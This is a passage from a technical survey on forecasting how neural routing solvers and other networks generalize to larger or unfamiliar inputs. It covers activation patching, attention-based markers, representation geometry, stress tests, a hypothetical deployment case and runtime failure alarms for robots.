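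Large edits may produce vectors unlike any the network normally computes. At α = 5, the edit was about 25% as long as the original vector, and the edited vector had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. At α = 10, these figures were 50% and 0.90. The vectors therefore did not move far, but the network might still be unable to produce them itself. The random-direction control is more reassuring, since equally large edits in random directions had little effect.

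Alternatively, the edits may steer the model toward an area rather than along a planned route. Cities two to five steps beyond a′ are usually close to it, while the cities in the second control are often farther away. Editing cities that are near a′ but not on its route would distinguish the two explanations.

A second experiment avoids unnatural vectors by changing the map. Whenever the model gave a′ a probability above 20%, Askari and colleagues moved the next few cities on its route closer together. This increased LEHD's preference for a′, especially later in the tour. The effect on POMO was much smaller. LEHD's preference did not change meaningfully when they moved the cities in random directions or moved a city that was about ten steps ahead.

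Moving the next few cities farther apart also made no meaningful difference. If LEHD compares the two routes, this change should have reduced its preference for the a′ route by making that route longer. The experiments are good evidence that cities beyond the next move influence LEHD's choice, but weaker evidence that it compares complete short plans.

### Changing where the tour seems to end

A closed tour has to return to its starting city, so a good solver should take that city's position into account. Askari and colleagues replaced the starting city's vector with that of another visited city, a technique called *activation patching*, and let the model finish the tour. They then found the largest set of remaining cities that the original and patched tours visited in the same order, and divided its size by the number of remaining cities. They repeated the comparison with the original order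 reversed. The angle in the table is measured at the current city, between the directions to the true starting city and its replacement.

| Angle | LEHD, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, same order | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 60–90° | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 120–150° | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 150–180° | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

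Moving the apparent end of the tour to the opposite side tended to make LEHD visit the remaining cities in reverse, but hardly changed POMO's order. LEHD's next choice depended more on the end's direction than on its distance, since replacement ends in roughly the same direction but much nearer or farther away affected that choice least.

The results for AM make it harder to connect this insensitivity with failure on large maps. In the first half of AM's tours, the same-order figure fell from 0.63 at small angles to 0.38 at the largest, so AM does respond to the starting city. Yet AM, which has the same basic design as POMO, also does badly at 500 cities.

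POMO's insensitivity also didn't extend to vehicle routing. With 500 customers and a replaced depot, POMO's same-order figure was 0.17 even at angles below 30°, compared with 0.50 for LEHD. Askari and colleagues suggest that replacing the depot often sends a vehicle to a different group of customers.

LEHD also places the current city in a similar part of its vector space on every map. In the fourth decoder layer, the vectors of current cities from different 100-city maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.38 for random unvisited cities. If LEHD relies on this common reference point, a lower similarity between current-city vectors from small and large maps could be a sign that it will fail on the large ones. This could be checked without solved routes, but the published measurements cover only 100-city maps.

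### Crowded cities and distant cities

Other explanations of failure start from the design of the network rather than from its routes. Fang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INViT*, the paper that introduced that solver, propose that an encoder gives crowded cities nearly identical vectors. They call this *embedding aliasing*. If h(x) is the vector of a city at position x, and L is a fixed number that depends on the network, then

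‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

The distance between the closest two of n random cities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the limit on how much their vectors can differ is about a tenth as large at 1,000 cities as at 100. At some size, the decoder will no longer be able to distinguish the two cities.

But confusing the two closest cities in a map barely affects the route, because they are practically in the same place. Confusing ordinary neighbours would matter more, and their spacing shrinks by a factor of only about 3.2. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish the size at which the vectors become too similar. A direct test would measure how reliably a probe can pick the nearer of two neighbouring cities from their vectors. If aliasing causes the failure, the probe's accuracy should fall with size before the routes get worse. Fang and colleagues did not measure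 aliasing.

Their indirect evidence comes from removing a layer that rescales each group of nearby cities to fill the unit square. For a version of INViT that uses two such groups, this raised the average gap from 7.8% to 26.3% at 1,000 cities and from 8.0% to 66.4% at 10,000. Crowding clearly matters, but aliasing is only one possible reason. Without rescaling, the network receives groups of cities much tighter than any in training, and it could handle them badly even if their vectors stayed distinct.

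Fang and colleagues' second explanation is that distant cities interfere. They trained models on maps of 50 or 100 cities and measured how much of the encoder's attention went to cities outside each city's 100 nearest neighbours. On larger maps, this share came close to 100%. Yet in good tours, the next city is among the eight nearest available ones more than 98% of the time.

This measure has to rise with map size unless attention is very local. On a 100-city map, the share of attention outside the nearest 100 cities is always zero. If a network spread its attention evenly, the share would be about 50% on a 200-city map, 80% on a 500-city map and 90% on a 1,000-city map. The measure therefore needs an even spread as a baseline. Fang and colleagues also did not show that it rises before route quality falls.

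*Distance-aware Attention Reshaping* (2024) describes a similar spreading of attention and suggests two causes. On a larger map, each good candidate has more neighbours that look equally good, and unrelated cities may get high scores by chance. The attention scaling that Xiao and colleagues proposed gives some idea of how much the spreading matters. It reduced LEHD's gap at 1,000 cities from 3.17% to 2.59%, leaving most of the gap. For a POMO vehicle-routing model trained on 50 customers, it raised the gap at 200 customers from 11.3% to 15.4%.

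### Vectors that must serve every later decision

According to the light-decoder explanation, each city's vector has to serve for every later move. *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* tested part of this explanation by adding irrelevant random customers. For AM and POMO, the encoder processed all the customers but the decoder routed only the original ones. At every step, LEHD and BQ kept the extra customers until just before the final decoder layer. The table shows the gaps with no extra customers and with the number of customers doubled.

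| | 100 to route | 100 to route, 100 extra | 500 to route | 500 to route, 500 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 1.0% | 1.9% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| AM | 7.1% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 23.7% |
| LEHD | 3.6% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 12.1% |
| BQ | 2.7% | 16.0% | 3.2% | 14.0% |

The models that cope best with large problems were the most sensitive to irrelevant customers, so ranking models by how well they withstand this interference would have given the wrong forecast. The study attributes this to LEHD's layers being specialised for the part of the problem that remains.

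In the 500-customer test, POMO's encoder processed 1,000 customers without making the routes worse, but when POMO had to route 1,000 customers, its gap was 111%. Having more customers to encode therefore can't be the main cause of the larger gap. Part of it may come from vehicle capacity, which rose from 100 to 250 between these tests and made each vehicle's route longer. In another test in the same study, a modified POMO beat LEHD by about 2% on 100-customer problems at the training capacity of 50, but lost by about 3% at a capacity of 500.

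The study attributes the poor results to the simple decoder, which fails to use the information in the vectors. Removing normalization layers from POMO reduced the gap at 1,000 customers from 111% to 33%. Adding two encoder layers to that version reduced the gap to 30%, while strengthening the decoder instead reduced it to 18%. A fuller redesign, also trained on varied sizes and capacities, reached 6.8%, compared with LEHD's 4.9%. The redesigned model still computes its vectors only once, so fixed vectors alone are not enough to predict a collapse.

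Another experiment in the study suggests that the encoder is the problem. Retraining only POMO's encoder on large problems reduced the gap at 1,000 customers to 9.6%, and retraining only its decoder reduced it to 15.2%. The study interprets this as a sign that the decoder is too simple to adapt, but it could equally mean that the encoder's vectors were at fault.

If fixed vectors are the problem, recomputing them from only the remaining cities should change a model's choices more as maps get larger. We could measure this at any map size without reference routes, but a POMO model trained only on 100-city maps might also handle small sets of remaining cities badly. Nobody appears to have tracked this measure across map sizes.

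Recomputing the vectors also doesn't prevent a model from getting worse as the number of cities grows. In tests by Fang and colleagues on uniform maps, LEHD's gap was 2.8% at 1,000 cities, 15.8% at 5,000 and 24.1% at 10,000, while the best version of INViT stayed at about 6%. Fixed vectors can't explain LEHD's decline, but crowding or interference could. Larger networks can postpone the decline. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), the larger models trained on 100 cities had gaps below 1.3% at 1,000 cities on three layouts, though the gaps still grew with the number of cities.

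### Whether the strategy would have given a warning

Askari and colleagues examined the strategies of AM and POMO after researchers knew that both do badly on large maps, so the sweeping and dipping is an after-the-fact explanation. But the pattern is already clear in POMO's tours at 50 cities, and anyone could have measured it in advance, without large maps or reference routes.

An analyst would have lacked a reason to think the pattern harmful. POMO's routes were nearly as good as LEHD's on uniform 100-city maps, so dipping did little harm at that size. As with the strips, a forecast depends on how the pattern changes with the number of cities. Nobody has published such a forecast, but an analyst could have counted the dips in POMO's tours and in optimal tours at 20, 50 and 100 cities. If POMO's excess grew steadily, that would have been some reason to expect trouble at 500.

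Vehicle routing gives a rough idea of what might have happened. Its routes are too short for many dips, so Askari and colleagues counted how often a vehicle moved back towards the depot on its way out, or away from it on its way back. On smaller problems, AM's and POMO's vehicles did this about equally often. At 1,000 customers, AM's did it much less often than POMO's, and the gaps were 64% for AM and 302% for POMO. The measure is consistent with performance at 1,000 customers, but on smaller problems it would not have shown that POMO would fail much worse than AM.

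The evidence also covers few models. Of the four solvers with their original training, the two that dip often are the two that fail at 500 cities, but this could be chance. A proper test would be to train many versions of POMO with different seeds and training maps, measure their strategies at 100 cities, and use those measurements to forecast their gaps at 500. The retrained POMO would be a good case to include, because the version that scored better at 100 and 200 uniform cities did worse at 500. If a measure of strategy at 100 cities had correctly predicted which version would do better at 500, it would have beaten a stress test at twice the training size.

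## Predicting how unseen models will generalize from in-distribution measurements

Large collections of trained networks, like the one just proposed for POMO, already exist for other tasks. Several groups have measured the internals of dozens or hundreds of networks on familiar data alone, then checked whether the measurements predicted which networks would do well on unfamiliar data. These experiments come closest to a true advance forecast, but unlike Mohsenvand's forecasts, almost all of them involve new kinds of string, sentence or image rather than larger problems.

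### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. Every string to accept was properly nested, such as (()()), and every string to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Two rules fit this data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers but are not properly nested, such as `())(`, and the training data contained none of these.

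The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 training runs, which differed in starting weights or data order. Every network was at least 99% accurate on new strings like those in training. On 1,000 disputed strings, 66 networks accepted every one, as the counting rule does, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule would. Many of the rest fell in between. The disputed strings were no longer than those in training, so they don't test generalization to greater length.

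Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a disputed string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on the training data, where it gives the wrong answer for about half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect the rule is left over from early in training, and the finished network suppresses it only on strings like those in the training data. If so, some failures come from parts of a network that have no visible effect at the training scale.

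### An attention pattern that predicts nesting

The network gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined how much weight each attention head gives to each parenthesis at that point. They call a position a *violation* if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to and including it. Here is a string that the network should reject under both rules:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
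|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other position, or gives every violation less. A *hierarchical head* does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. We might expect such heads in networks that use the nesting rule, because that rule rejects any string with a violation.

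No single-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned to nest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the disputed strings (a precision of 0.96). Of the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had the head (a recall of 0.68). The others lacked it partly because a network can apply the nesting rule with almost even attention. A missing head would therefore work less well as a warning of the counting rule, since it would also flag 32% of the networks that nest.

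In the earlier held-out tests, the pattern was a worse predictor than the training settings on randomly chosen networks (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.95) but a better one on networks with an unseen depth and weight decay (0.73 against 0.54). The second comparison matters more to someone who has trained the first network of a new design, because no earlier networks share its settings.

But the 0.54 is weak evidence against the settings, which were almost bound to score near 0.5. Each test with unseen settings ranked 30 networks with the same depth and weight decay, so their settings differed only in width, which had no detectable effect on the rule a network learned. The 0.73 is good evidence that attention can distinguish networks with nearly identical settings, but it doesn't show that settings are useless for forecasting a new design. Researchers could test that by holding out several combinations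 of settings at once and ranking the networks across all of them.

Understanding the pattern also didn't make the forecast more accurate. Li and colleagues trained a second predictor on five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the string. It did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both kinds of test, without using the idea of a violation. But it must be trained on a collection of networks with known results, while a researcher can look for a hierarchical head in a single network after guessing which two rules the network might have learned.

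### The same test with English questions

The second task was to turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving either "the first auxiliary" or "the main-clause auxiliary" to the front gave the right answer. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The main-clause rule correctly moves "does", while the first-auxiliary rule moves "doesn't".

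Li and colleagues studied 79 Transformers with six layers, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on familiar sentences. The sign this time was a head in the first three layers that, just before the question began, put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. It was present in 59 networks. The published precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply these counts:

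| | Mostly main-clause rule | Mostly first-verb rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 |

The improvement over guessing is modest. Two-thirds of the networks learned the main-clause rule, compared with 76% of those with the head and 40% of those without it. Predicting that every network without the head learned the wrong rule would identify 12 of the 26 that did, and 8 of the 20 predictions would be incorrect.

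Even so, this result is the most relevant to someone choosing between training runs that differ only in seed, as the breadth-first search networks did.

### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues then tested whether the parenthesis networks used their hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule. Most of these heads fall into two types. A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to violations. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the last parenthesis in the string is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to non-violating positions. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only sign-matching heads and 9% had only violation-detecting ones.

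In the test, Li and colleagues replaced the weights in every head with equal weights, which removes any pattern. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer disputed strings, as expected if they had been using those heads to nest. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so this is the pattern mentioned earlier that weakened the rule it predicted. Both patterns were about equally associated with nesting. Changing one head at a time gave similar but weaker results. They suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

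This reversal applies to heads sorted by their behaviour on the disputed strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the disputed ones. When heads were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening tended to reduce nesting for both types. The English networks showed no reversal either. Flattening their predictive heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point.

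More generally, ablating a component on familiar data can reveal little about what it does on other data. Flattening all the attention in the parenthesis networks reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and the size of this reduction correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on disputed strings. Someone who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. Ablating a routing model only on 100-city maps could be misleading in the same way.

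### Whether a warning sign has to be a cause

Li and colleagues argue that an indicator is useful if it predicts what a network will do, whether or not the network relies on it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate its behaviour when the inputs change. A feature that only accompanied correct answers on familiar inputs may stop doing so.

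They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion parameters, using five tasks and ten ways of changing the inputs. The aim was to predict whether each individual answer was right. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, requires some knowledge of how the model does the task. For example, in one task the model has to complete a record with the country of a given city:

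1. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, the researchers find the part of its internal vectors that carries the country. If they copy this part from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Tokyo, the answer should change to France.
2. They run the model on a new prompt and record its answer, which may be wrong.
3. They copy the same part from the new prompt into several of the old prompts.
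4. The score is how often the old prompts now produce the new prompt's answer.

A high score means the answer came through the mechanism that usually gives correct answers, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its output and with two probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. One probe reads the vector at the end of the prompt, and the other reads the part that carries the answer. The table lists AUROCs for five of the ten changes.

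| Task and change | Confidence (best of four versions) | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, causal part | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a range? New currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Which name isn't repeated? Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | over 0.99 |
| Which country is a city in? Example cities all from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice. Distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
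| Don't reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. It had no such lead on familiar inputs. On the price task, for example, the end-of-prompt probe scored 0.96 and the simulation 0.91, so someone choosing a method by those scores would have picked the probe. But the probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency sign changed.

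The same thing happens gradually in the country task. Huang and colleagues varied which country the example cities came from. With cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored 0.74, but the simulation still scored 0.93.

Only the Harry Potter task made inputs larger, lengthening the passages the model had to avoid identifying from 10–64 words to 128. Confidence did better than the simulation on this task. This is weak evidence about input size, because the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% and a longer passage doesn't require more steps of reasoning. The result also depended heavily on which words the confidence score covered. It was 0.93 for the answer itself and 0.63 for the first few words of output.

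These results don't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who predicted which rule a whole network would follow. Counterfactual simulation instead predicts individual answers, and it has to run the model on the new inputs, so it can't forecast failures before those inputs are available. Its test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When a model is right 96% of the time, a method that scores well on such balanced sets can still raise mostly false alarms.

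The table also suggests that finding a causal part of the model isn't enough. On the price task, an ordinary probe of that part scored only 0.69, which means much of the simulation's advantage came from copying the part into other prompts and observing the effect. Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

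A part of a model that causes a behavior on familiar data may not cause it on other data. Lee and colleagues cite work on a feature that appeared to control whether a language model refuses a request. Researchers identified the feature from chat-formatted text, and it failed to generalize to ordinary web text. The sign-matching heads that switched on disputed strings are a similar case.

Banerjee and colleagues offer newer evidence for causal measures. Their score compares circuits across familiar styles of image. Its rank correlation with accuracy on a new style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out familiar images and 0.58 for the best of three measures of activation similarity. However, the 48 classifiers covered every combination of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization, and they grouped clearly by training method. Ordinary training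 gave low circuit scores and low accuracy, while a method designed to find features that hold across styles gave high values of both. The classifiers' settings alone might therefore have ranked them well, as settings did for the parenthesis networks, but the published comparison doesn't include that baseline.

The parenthesis networks allow the most direct comparison of causal and non-causal signs because they contain both. One type of head supported nesting and the other suppressed it, but both predicted it about equally well. This is evidence that a sign need not be causal to forecast how similar networks will behave on similar inputs. Huang and colleagues' results are a good reason to prefer a causal sign when the inputs change in ways the earlier networks never faced, although the sign still needs testing on the new inputs.

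### Compressed classes and transfer to new ones

Chou and colleagues looked for markers in the arrangement of an image classifier's vectors. The layer before the output turns each picture into a vector, so all the pictures of one class form a cloud of points. The output layer separates these clouds with flat boundaries. Three quantities describe how easy they are to separate:

- The *effective dimension*, D, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud spreads. It gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.
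- The *effective radius*, R, is how widely a cloud spreads relative to the length of the vector to its centre.
- The *effective utility*, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how efficiently compressing the clouds helps to separate them. It falls if the network keeps squeezing the clouds without making them easier to separate.

To measure separability, imagine projecting the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions. If N is the smallest number of dimensions that leaves at least an even chance of separating P clouds, then

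N = P × D / ( Ψ × (1 + 1/R²) )

A smaller N means the classes are easier to separate. For example, one set of published weights for the MobileNet classifier has D = 13.07 and Ψ = 0.956, and a newer set has D = 10.06 and Ψ = 0.924. If R were 1 for both, separating two classes would take about 13.7 dimensions with the older weights and 10.9 with the newer ones.

The newer weights are better on the original classes, as we might expect. But Chou and colleagues found that low dimension and low utility were both associated with worse results on new classes. They think such networks have specialised too much. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can ignore the shape of a cat's ears, but ear shape could be essential for telling breeds apart.

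The researchers trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each architecture, they used 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, two training algorithms and three seeds. All the networks classified between 88% and 95% of new photographs correctly. The researchers then froze each network, trained a new output layer on 100 different classes, and used its accuracy as the out-of-distribution score. Dimension and utility correlated strongly and positively with this score in every architecture, while in-distribution accuracy correlated weakly and inconsistently. The pattern also held for networks of different sizes and for a second set of new classes.

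A simpler measure, the *participation ratio*, was also a strong predictor:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λs are a cloud's variances along its independent directions. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6, because most of the spread is in one direction. Chou and colleagues compared their markers with many other internal measures, but not with learning rate and weight decay. Those two settings were the main differences between models with the same architecture, so we don't know how much the markers improve on predictions made from the settings alone.

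### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

The more practical test used the 20 architectures mentioned earlier, each with an older and a newer set of weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The newer weights always had higher ID accuracy. For each architecture, Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with clearly higher dimension and utility would do better on nine new tasks, such as identifying flowers, cars and skin conditions. They made no prediction when the differences were too small to measure reliably.

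The paper's text mentions predictions for 15 architectures, but its results cover 14, which makes 126 comparisons. The markers were right in 92 of them. The published accuracies also let us score two simpler rules on the same comparisons, one of which was a tie:

| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older set | 85 (67%) |
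| Higher ID accuracy | 40 (32%) |

The markers easily beat ID accuracy, which is what most people would use. They hardly beat the rule of always choosing the older weights, because they selected the same weights as that rule for 13 of the 14 architectures. The whole difference comes from Wide ResNet, where the markers selected the newer weights and were right on eight of nine tasks. The markers were still useful, because nobody would have known beforehand that the older weights were usually better, but only one architecture tested whether they could identify an exception.

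The 14 architectures aren't independent either, as eight belong to the RegNet family. On the largest model, a vision Transformer called ViT-H/14, the markers were right on only one of nine tasks. Other markers and pairs of markers scored between 62% and 76%, so the evidence doesn't favour dimension and utility in particular.

Switching to new classes also differs from changing the problem's size. Each target task had its own newly trained output layer, so the experiment measured how well a network's vectors could be reused for another task. A routing model on a 1,000-city map performs the same task as before and keeps its output layer. When Chou and colleagues kept the ten original classes and corrupted the pictures with noise, fog or other distortions, ID accuracy was the best predictor. That case is arguably closer to a larger map, and it does not support the geometric markers.

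### What a matching routing experiment would need

The experiments proposed earlier, with many versions of LEHD or POMO, would need models that perform equally well at the training size but differently at larger sizes. Changing only the seed may not produce enough variation. Researchers could check this by training 20 copies of POMO with different seeds and running them on 1,000-city maps. If the gaps were all similar, the researchers could also vary the normalization or the training maps, then keep only the models whose gaps at 100 cities were within, say, 0.1 percentage points of each other.

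Each combination of settings should have several seeds, so that the test can show whether a marker distinguishes models with the same settings. The marker would also have to predict the gap at 1,000 cities better than the gap at 200 cities does, because the gap at 200 takes little compute to measure. The hardest part may be training enough models. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between a marker and the gap at 1,000 cities would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. With 100 models, the interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63.

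Breadth-first search is an easier place to start because its networks are small and each one either floods or doesn't. The existing 23 runs, six of which failed, are too few to test a marker, because one with no predictive value would score an AUROC above 0.73 about one time in 20. With 100 runs and the same failure rate, that threshold would fall to 0.61.

The markers would need some adapting. Effective dimension requires classes. Breadth-first search has them, because each node is either reached or not reached, but routing doesn't. For a routing model, the participation ratio could be computed from the city vectors without classes. The circuit score requires familiar data from more than one source, and its rank correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.5 when Banerjee and colleagues used a single style of image. For routing, the sources could be maps of 20, 50 and 100 cities, all within the training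 range. If a model's circuits already change between those sizes, they may change further at 1,000 cities.

Hierarchical heads are harder to apply to routing. Li and colleagues knew both rules that a network might have learned, but nobody has a similar list for routing, where a model's gap can also grow gradually without the model switching rules. Bellman-Ford is more promising because we know the correct rule and can adapt counterfactual simulation to it. Researchers could find the part of a node's vector that stores its distance, copy a large value from a big unsolved graph into a small one, and check whether the neighbours' distances update correctly. They could calculate the correct distances with simple arithmetic, without solving the big graph.

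## Combining internal checks with stress tests before and during deployment

The breadth-first search networks offer the most direct comparison between internal checks and stress tests, because *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* considers both for the same task. Tests on deep, dense graphs exposed the floods in both the study's network and the benchmark's. A range audit could not distinguish failing seeds from sound ones, and it would probably have missed the benchmark's floods. On this evidence, testing is better for finding failures, while intervening on a network's internals is better for finding their cause and sometimes a repair.

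The tests worked only because someone thought to make graphs that were both deep and dense. An audit, which takes one run per graph, would have given a reason to test density.

| | Stress test | Range audit | Marker learned from other models | Runtime alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Target-scale problems | Yes, or imitations | Yes, or imitations | No | Yes, as they arrive |
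| Correct answers | Yes, or good reference routes | No | Only for the other models | To set the threshold |
| Other trained models | No | No | Dozens to hundreds | No |
| Main cost | Reference answers | One run per problem | Training and testing the other models | Extra computation in every run |
| Earliest warning | Before deployment | Before deployment | Before target problems exist | During a run |
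| Failures it misses | Kinds of problem left out of the test | Wrong rules applied to ordinary values | Failures unlike those of the other models | Failures that resemble normal runs |

### An order of work

Someone with a single trained model can rarely use the third column, but can combine the others in five steps:

1. Describe the target scale. Write down the expected sizes, degrees, depths, values and layouts, and set the failure threshold. Time a classical solver on a few of these problems too. Stop if the classical solver is already fast enough, or if nobody can say what the target problems will look like, because no test could then represent them.
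2. Compare the inputs and internal values on unsolved target problems with those from training. Values outside the training range are a reason to test, since many sound models have them. Stop if the model contradicts itself, for example if a graph network's answer changes with an input that has no bearing on it. Routing models nearly always vary a little when the map rotates, so for them the variation has to exceed the failure threshold.
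3. Stress test the factors that are furthest outside their range, first alone and then together at full scale. Stop if the model misses the threshold or loses to a simple hand-written rule.
4. Use the internals to choose further tests. Stop if these tests fail and there is no reliable way to recognise such problems in advance.
5. Set a limit on use, and send everything beyond it to another solver. Stop if so many problems fall beyond the limit that the model no longer saves anything.

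Lee and colleagues propose the fourth step in general terms, as using a model's internals on familiar inputs to work out which inputs might cause trouble. Their example is models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Popular datasets let these models answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, which researchers discovered by trial and error with new test sets. They hope that interpretability could find such shortcuts directly, but warn that changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs and not on similar ones. A suspected shortcut is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

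For a graph network, the limit in the fifth step can use the *exact-timing radius* from *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*. This is the largest distance from the source at which the network marks at least 95% of nodes at the right step, provided it also does so at every shorter distance. The limit has to cover density as well as depth, because the networks that flooded in dense chains were exact in much deeper mazes.

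Whether a limit leaves any savings is simple arithmetic. If the model takes m seconds per problem, the classical solver takes c, and a share q of problems goes to the classical solver after the model has already run, the average time is m + qc. This is less than c only if

q < 1 − m / c

With m = 4 and c = 70, the model saves time as long as fewer than 94% of problems need the fallback.

### A hypothetical case: from 100 stops to 1,000

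In this invented example, a delivery company has a solver trained on maps of 100 evenly spread stops and wants to plan 400 routes a week with about 1,000 stops each. On 320 of its maps, the stops are spread fairly evenly over a city, and the other 80 cover groups of villages. Before testing, the company requires an average gap of at most 5% and gaps above 10% on at most 5% of maps. The solver takes 4 seconds per map and a good classical solver takes 70.

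The company runs a range audit on the learned solver's final layer, with cutoffs set so that about 2% of the numbers fall out of range on an ordinary training map. It then solves 200 maps of each kind with the classical solver and compares the results.

| Maps | Numbers out of range | Average gap | Gap above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stops, even | 2% | 0.6% | 0 of 200 |
| 1,000 stops, even | 11% | 3.4% | 3 of 200 |
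| 1,000 stops, villages | 6% | 9.1% | 71 of 200 |
| 100 stops, even, shrunk to 0.32 of the width | 10% | 0.9% | 0 of 200 |

The audit and the stress test give conflicting results. More numbers are out of range on the even maps, which pass the stress test, than on the village maps, which fail it. On the shrunken maps, crowding alone puts 10% of the numbers out of range but barely lengthens the routes, so most of the out-of-range numbers on the even maps come from a change that the solver can handle. The company should go by the stress test for both layouts. With 3 bad routes in 200, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate for even maps is 3.8%, which meets the target.

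The company then audits the 320 even maps it has to solve next week. On most of them, 9 to 13% of the numbers are out of range, but on 30 maps more than 25% are. These 30 maps contain apartment blocks, with up to 40 stops at almost the same point, and none of the 200 test maps had such blocks. The company makes 100 new test maps with apartment blocks and finds an average gap of 14%. The audit helped the company find a failure that the first stress test had missed. It was informative this time because it compared maps of the same size and general layout.

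The company sends the 80 village maps and the 30 maps with apartment blocks to the classical solver, and the remaining 290 to the network. This takes about 2.5 hours a week instead of 7.8. The company can sort the maps by checking for villages and for stops that nearly coincide. The network's internals helped to find this rule, but aren't needed to apply it.

Other unusual maps may turn up later, so the company keeps the 25% cutoff as an alarm and also solves ten randomly chosen network maps with the classical solver each week. If the policy began to fail on a fifth of the maps, a sample of ten would include at least one failure 89% of the time.

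### Alarms during a run

Research on runtime alarms is furthest along in robotics. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, an alarm for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. The alarm combines two scores.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the robot's situation is. The policy turns its camera images into a vector, called an *observation embedding*. A small network with fixed random weights processes this vector, and a second network learns to copy the first one's output using vectors from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference:

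novelty = ‖ copy's output − random network's output ‖

The copy is accurate on vectors like those it learned from and usually inaccurate on others.

The second score measures how undecided the policy is. FIPER samples many possible sequences of next movements and computes their entropy. Variance would be misleading, because if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its sampled movements vary widely even when both plans are clear. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

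The thresholds come from successful runs alone, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. One version records the highest score in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of these values. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 runs, so the chance that it exceeds all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). With ten earlier runs this is 9%, which is too high to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% or even 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing how many failures the alarm will catch would require failed runs as well.

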